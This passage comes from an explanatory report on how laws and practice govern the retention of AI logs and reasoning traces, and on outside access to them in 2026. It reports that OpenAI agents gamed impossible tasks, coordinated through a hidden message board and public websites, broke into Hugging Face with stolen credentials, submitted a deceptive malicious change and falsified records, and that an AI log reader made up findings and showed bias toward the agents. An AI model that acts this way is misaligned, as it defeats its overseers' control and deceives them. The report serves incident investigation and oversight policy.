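Two official Chinese bodies have issued non-binding guidance that goes beyond these duties. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework calls for a way to trace AI services, mainly through labels on content and digital certificates for public AI systems, but sets no retention period for prompts or traces. CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, gave more specific advice in March 2026, when it warned about weak security settings in the open-source agent OpenClaw. It advised users to isolate the agent, stop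 storing keys in readable form and set up complete auditing of operation logs.

That advice covers what the agent did, which an investigator would also need to know first. It was addressed to the people running the agent because open-source software on a user's own computer may have no provider that sees the tool calls. This gap affects many users, since OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The *Singapore Consensus* has contributors from Chinese and Western companies and research institutes, and lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents.

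None of the Chinese rules described here mentions reasoning traces. The traces may still be easier to obtain in China, because DeepSeek has returned its models' raw reasoning to developers since R1. A deployer can store that text without the provider's help. A trace that a public service displays to users is also arguably generated text under the content rules, but that does not determine how long the provider must keep it.

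### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main record-keeping duty covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loan decisions, medical care and the energy supply. Companies that develop such systems or use them to offer products and services must have a risk management plan, user protection measures and human supervision. They must also keep documents showing what they have done to make the system safe and reliable, for a period that the Act's enforcement decree sets at five years.

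South Korea's five-year duty covers documents about the system, so its closest EU equivalent is the ten-year rule for technical documentation, not the six-month minimum for logs. A lender could comply by keeping its risk plan, test reports and the names of the staff who supervise the system, without recording why the system rejected a particular customer.

The best argument for keeping traces comes from another part of the same article, which requires companies to prepare to explain, as far as is technically possible, the main criteria behind the system's final results. Korean data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions that affect them. A lender that has kept no inputs or intermediate steps can explain how its system generally works but will struggle to explain one decision from last year. However, neither law mentions the reasoning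 trace, and a lender could base its explanation on other evidence.

Developers of models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet the decree's other criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Such monitoring is hardly possible without logs, but the Act does not specify which logs to keep. The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company if it suspects a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large provider would probably worry more about an order to stop or correct the violation than about a fine.

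South Korea's security rules for personal data impose a more precise duty. Organisations must keep records of access to their personal data systems for at least one year, or two years for larger or more sensitive collections. These records include the account, the time, whose data it was and what the user did with it. If an agent looks up a customer through an employee's login, the record should therefore contain the tool call, although it may attribute the call to the employee.

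### Who must keep what

None of the retention duties in the table explicitly mentions reasoning traces, so the last column shows whether they are arguably included. "Reported" means the law requires companies to send information to an authority but sets no period for keeping the underlying logs. The table lists the authorities most directly involved. Others can often obtain existing records, as the Federal Trade Commission did with its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

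| Rule | Who | What | How long | Who can demand it | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | Supervisory authorities | Arguable, depending on the risks |
| US Justice Department memo | Companies that develop, deploy or use AI | No duty; records that permit a reliable account count in a company's favour | No period | Federal prosecutors, in an investigation | Arguable |
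| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Full text of redacted safety publications; incidents reported | 5 years for the full text | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Incidents and risk summaries reported | No period for generation logs | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | No |
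| California employment rules | Employers | Data used in or resulting from automated decisions | At least 4 years | Civil Rights Department; applicants who sue | Arguable, with a strong case |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Business communications and other specified records | 3 or 6 years for most | SEC, FINRA | Arguable if part of a business communication |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Prompts, outputs and audit trails that qualify as records | Set by the records schedule | National Archives, Congress; the public through information requests | Arguable if saved and used |
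| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least 6 months | Internet regulator, police | Doubtful |
| China, labelling rules | Providers of generative services | Log of who received content without a visible label | At least 6 months | Internet regulator and other authorities | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | Documents on safety and reliability measures | 5 years | Ministry of Science and ICT | Arguable only through the duty to explain |
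| South Korea, personal data security rules | Organisations that process personal data | Records of access to personal data | At least 1 or 2 years | Personal Information Protection Commission | No |

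## Who may read the logs, and what investigators got in 2026

Most of these laws give authorities, not victims, a right to see records. The wholesaler can ask the provider for the reasoning trace of the invoice run, but the provider can refuse unless their contract covers it or a court orders it. Auditors and investigators also depend largely on the provider's consent.

### Users

Chatbot users can normally read their own messages and the answers, and often a condensed version of the reasoning. The system prompt, the filters' verdicts and the raw reasoning stay with the provider.

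European law sometimes gives users more. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. If the company regards part of the answer as a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer gets. The applicant who got 61 points from the recruitment tool could rely on this ruling if the score largely decided her rejection. She would be entitled to an explanation, but not necessarily to the log behind it.

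### Business customers

A business customer can log its own prompts, tool calls and answers, but it usually gets the model's reasoning only as a summary or in encrypted form.

The main commercial reason for this is that returning raw traces to every customer would help rivals copy a provider's model. OpenAI found that smaller models learn more from exact traces than from summaries, and a small number may be enough. In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini, and it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The wholesaler, however, wants only one trace, which is no use for training a model. A provider could release the traces of reported incidents one at a time, and limit how many each customer gets so that a rival could not collect them by inventing complaints.

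Raw reasoning also contains things a provider would not want to publish. If a company avoids penalising a model for what it writes in its trace, so that the model does not learn to hide things, some traces will contain offensive guesses and dangerous details. OpenAI gave this as a reason for not showing raw traces, along with competition, when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. This is a good reason not to show traces to everyone, but it hardly applies to an investigator who has promised confidentiality and may need the offensive content as evidence, such as the guess about maternity leave in the recruitment case.

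Traces can also help attackers get past a filter by showing them why their last attempt failed, so they can adjust the next one. This works best if they get the trace immediately. An investigator can wait a few weeks, so delaying access would remove much of the attacker's advantage with little harm to the investigation.

DeepSeek discloses its models' raw reasoning, so the practice is workable, at least for a company that also gives away its models' weights and has less to protect.

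### Auditors and investigators

Auditors can read what their contract with the provider allows, and some already read models' raw reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems, access to their strongest internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a METR thread archived as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

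An incident investigator needs the full record of one event, which is often more sensitive than a selection of ordinary runs because it shows where the provider's defences failed. None of the laws described earlier gives a private investigator a right to that record, so investigators depend on the provider inviting them.

### Regulators, lawmakers and courts

Authorities can compel access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and told the company that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

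The FTC is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, since it has no special power over AI. Internal logs are useful here because they show what a company knew. If a provider advertises that its agents never exceed a customer's permissions, its incident records may show that it had seen them exceed those permissions. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a subpoena, and the FTC needs a federal court to enforce one. A company can't withhold a trace solely because it contains trade secrets, but the FTC must keep such material confidential.

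A subpoena is still a limited way to investigate an incident. It cannot recover what the company deleted before receiving it. The FTC looks for violations of the law, which may have little to do with why a model behaved as it did, and the agency does not have to publish what it learns.

Lawmakers may get no answer if they request information without a subpoena. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two Democratic congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to the company to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. The letter had no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House of Representatives, which they did in November. Congress has also questioned outside experts, including METR's president,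 who gave a Senate subcommittee a public account of the attack and of similar incidents at other companies (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Authorities could not have used Article 21 of the AI Act, which gives them access to logs, because it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet.

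Courts can compel the most disclosure. One ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the publishers suing it. But courts act slowly and usually let only the parties in a case see the records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed public account by outsiders who have read a provider's logs concerns that July attack. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

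Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one eventually ran its own code on the platform's servers. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

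Hugging Face also had logs, and its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The article says the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tests, which is what their actions looked like.

The reasoning traces pointed to a different motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had already concluded that their task was impossible, and the group had worked out how to produce the code that counted as a solution, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Better protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' main motive, but giving them solvable tasks might have.

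### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to examine the incident. On 29 July the two organisations agreed that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July and address seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August. They took no payment but accepted computing credit and used about $400,000 of it.

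At first the investigators had around 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to turn up in that search, so the sample was a poor basis for estimating how many there were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board's address. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with raw reasoning. The investigators could now look at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and they found that more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

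The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which often appeared in the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

The message board consisted of 1.2 million entries, because the agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators reassembled these into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The same store held another 18.8 million entries, which the investigators could examine only with the help of an OpenAI researcher. None of those looked like deliberate communication.

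OpenAI's staff were cooperative. Nine researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth, and the company raised the limit on their analysis from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also had to switch off a safety filter for them, because the filter, which is meant to block help with cyberattacks, had interfered with their attempts to analyse one.

### What the investigators lacked

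In July, shortly before the work began, METR published a list of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares the list, as The Decoder reports it, with what Wijk and colleagues had.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
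| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented reruns that could have tested which messages or instructions made agents join the attack. Supervised use on an isolated computer might have been a reasonable compromise.

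The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The order of events matters in an incident with 1,200 participants because a message can only have influenced an agent that read it before acting. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its working environment had been reset. To estimate the gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some basic questions remain unanswered, such as why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Someone with direct access to the infrastructure might have found the answer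 in its logs.

The investigators could not be sure that the records were intact. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though all of these entries were small and obvious tests. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion and think one unlikely, but they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly given an outside party a root hash of the board's contents, checking the board against the last hash would have exposed any later change to the entries it covered. OpenAI also assured the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not verify this without access to the original systems.

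### An AI model as log reader

The transcripts were too long for anyone to have read in full. Semafor estimates that they are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels, which would take three people about nine years to read if each read a novel a day.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the model, often with many subordinate copies, searched the transcripts for patterns, picked out passages for the humans to inspect, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The cost was $400,000 for 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript.

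The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and it reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. Spot checks often miss rare errors. If one in a thousand of the model's findings is wrong, a person who checks 200 at random has only an 18% chance of coming across at least one wrong finding (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

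Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face project. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Such errors are worse than random ones because they all point in the same direction, and the investigators warn that their picture of the agents' deception may be too charitable.

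Finally, Sol, which read the logs, had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It had worked with other agents on things it knew were unwanted. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. One of them wrote in a post archived by The Code that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage and had gained a fairly good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. This investigator expects such work to get harder.

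A model from another company would at least not be examining copies of itself. But to use one through its usual service, OpenAI would have to send millions of pages of raw reasoning to a competitor, which it wants to avoid. An open-weight model could run on OpenAI's own machines but would probably be less capable. Investigators could also plant known misdeeds in copies of the transcripts and count how many the model reports. That would reveal blind spots and bias, though a model that recognised the test could pass it and still mislead them elsewhere.

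### Objections to the terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited quotations from the raw reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. These paraphrases are better evidence than a provider's own summaries because they come from outsiders who had seen the original, but readers still can't check the wording. A hundred short quotations seem unlikely to help a rival train a model, but they might reveal something about OpenAI's training methods.

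Critics objected to the redactions, the small team of three, the six-day limit, and OpenAI's choice of the questions and dates. The investigation did not cover the improvised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used during training since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs would work. Some critics also argued that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation are not independent, and that these investigators should have withdrawn when OpenAI refused a wider scope.

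The objection to the scope is strong, and people without access to OpenAI's logs soon added evidence for it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found activity by OpenAI's agents in the public records of other websites. From May to July, agents edited a teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times to post links that other agents could use in their tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news article. The agents had written their database queries and one user's access key into those requests. Such records show that something happened and roughly when, but only OpenAI has the logs that could explain it.

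In the report, Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement but acknowledge that METR's dependence on good relations with companies affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. So did their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their substantive conclusions and point out that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

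Readers can reasonably trust the main findings, which are embarrassing for OpenAI and rest on far more evidence than outsiders had seen before. But they cannot know which sentences would have been more critical if the investigators had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again. The investigators' report also does not help readers judge OpenAI's response. OpenAI described its own investigation in a 37-page report, published the same day as the investigators' 91-page report (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and did not verify its claims.

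### Evaluators inside the company

An investigation that begins two weeks after an incident depends on what the provider kept. One alternative is to have outsiders work at the company all the time. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see this material can share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

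EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under this arrangement. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it decides what falls into them. Under earlier terms, it had the right to block the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of a report from August.

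In practice, however, Anthropic redacted nothing from that review. In November, METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

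| METR's work in 2026 | Main material | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models with raw reasoning; other non-public evidence | Non-public evidence | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; message board | Any non-public information | Some figures and training details; raw quotations beyond thirty |
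| Review of Anthropic's August report | That report only | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, October | Extensive internal evidence | Any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

A reviewer who has seen only a finished report knows few secrets, so there is little to remove from the published review. Reviewers with deeper access reach better-founded conclusions, but outsiders are less able to check them.

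Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, and independent scientists, who have less to gain from rapid development, could form their own views. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether the examination was rigorous or friendly. Cotra concedes that her own team published its methods in the Hugging Face case but not its prompts or code. When evidence stays secret, METR's readers can still learn how much they are taking on trust. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

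Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because resident bank examiners work for the state, and the bank can neither send them away nor choose what they see. They also publish very little, since the law keeps their findings on individual banks confidential, whereas METR has weaker powers but publishes more. Anthropic wants to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public money would help, given that reading roughly a week of logs used up $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credit.

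### Reading rooms, audit levels and accident boards

A secure reading room addresses the fear of copying most directly. Courts already use this method for source code. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to inspect its training data in a secured room at its offices, on a computer without internet access and with no recording devices allowed. Ezell and colleagues propose similar supervised access for severe incidents. A reading room would work well for the wholesaler's invoice run, because a person can read one trace in a few minutes and note two account numbers. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the room would also need enough computing power to run a capable AI model over roughly a billion words, and someone would have to decide whose model to use.

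Graded audit levels would make it clearer how much access an auditor had, though they would not give anyone new access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest involves a time-limited audit, and the highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An auditor who has read 50 summaries and one who has searched every raw trace can now both write that they reviewed the logs. A published level would let an insurer or a large customer tell them apart. The Hugging Face investigation would be hard to grade, however, because it examined the agents' reasoning in great depth but left out most of what surrounded that reasoning. A published level should therefore come with a list of the records the auditor saw.

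The critics who wanted more independence often point to aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can enter accident sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas, and it sets the scope of its own investigations. The airline and the manufacturer contribute experts who know the aircraft, but they do not help write the analysis. To encourage openness, US law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. METR's July proposal is more modest. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and outsiders would lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with a quick first report on the basic facts and a fuller inquiry that might take months.

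An AI accident board would need a law, a budget and staff who understand training methods that companies keep secret. It would also need a threshold for opening an investigation, because it could not spend months on every incident. According to The Decoder, METR's early-2026 report alone documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. The board might take over only incidents that harm people outside the company or in which a model defeats its developer's controls, and leave the rest to contracted auditors.

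Aviation law also has a rule for cockpit voice recordings, which are much like reasoning traces. They capture private and sometimes embarrassing talk, and pilots long worried about who would hear it. The board may not publish the recording, but it must release the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, and the airline has no say in which parts those are. Under a similar rule, the investigators at OpenAI could have decided for themselves how many of their hundred quotations readers needed.
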